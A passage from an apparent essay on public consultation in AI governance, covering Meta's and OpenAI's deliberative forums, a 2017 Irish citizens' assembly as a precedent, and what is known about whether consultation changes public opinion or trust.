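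Meta's conduct also suggests that its forums had limited influence. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and the company removed that provision after Reuters asked about it. By then Meta had held two forums on how chatbots and agents should treat people.

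The companies can reasonably reply that these are experiments. A company would be rash to bind itself to a method before anyone knows whether it works, and a thousand Americans have no obvious right to set rules for users in India. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say organisers must define explicitly which public they mean. Publishing the principles also helps people who didn't take part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that outsiders can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of the workers who rate a model's answers.

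This was a good defence in 2023, but it is weaker now. OpenAI has shown that it can turn survey answers into new rules, so it could promise in advance to follow the public on some questions. The changes companies have made so far, a principle about disability and some edits to the Model Spec, required them to give up very little. It would be more impressive if a company followed the public's advice when it didn't want to.

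Public consultation can matter without being legally binding. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion. The assembly couldn't change the law, but parliament had committed to considering its report, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An AI company could similarly promise to publish a panel's recommendations and explain any that it rejects. But the company would still have the final say, which in Ireland belonged to the voters.

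### What is still only a hope

Campaigners have reasonable evidence that reading about catastrophe makes people a little more worried about it, and that reading about nearer harms is more likely to make them act. Participants in deliberative polls also change their minds. But these studies mostly measured opinions within minutes or days, so they give little reason to expect lasting changes. The advice to tell people about real incidents is plausible but depends heavily on Engagious's focus groups.

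The exercises held so far offer little evidence that consulting the public makes it trust AI companies more, because they measured only participants' views, and almost no one else has heard of these exercises. Slovic's nuclear study suggests that giving citizens real power raises trust. An AI company could test this by letting a randomly chosen panel of citizens make one decision, such as whether to release a particular model, and polling the rest of the country before and after.
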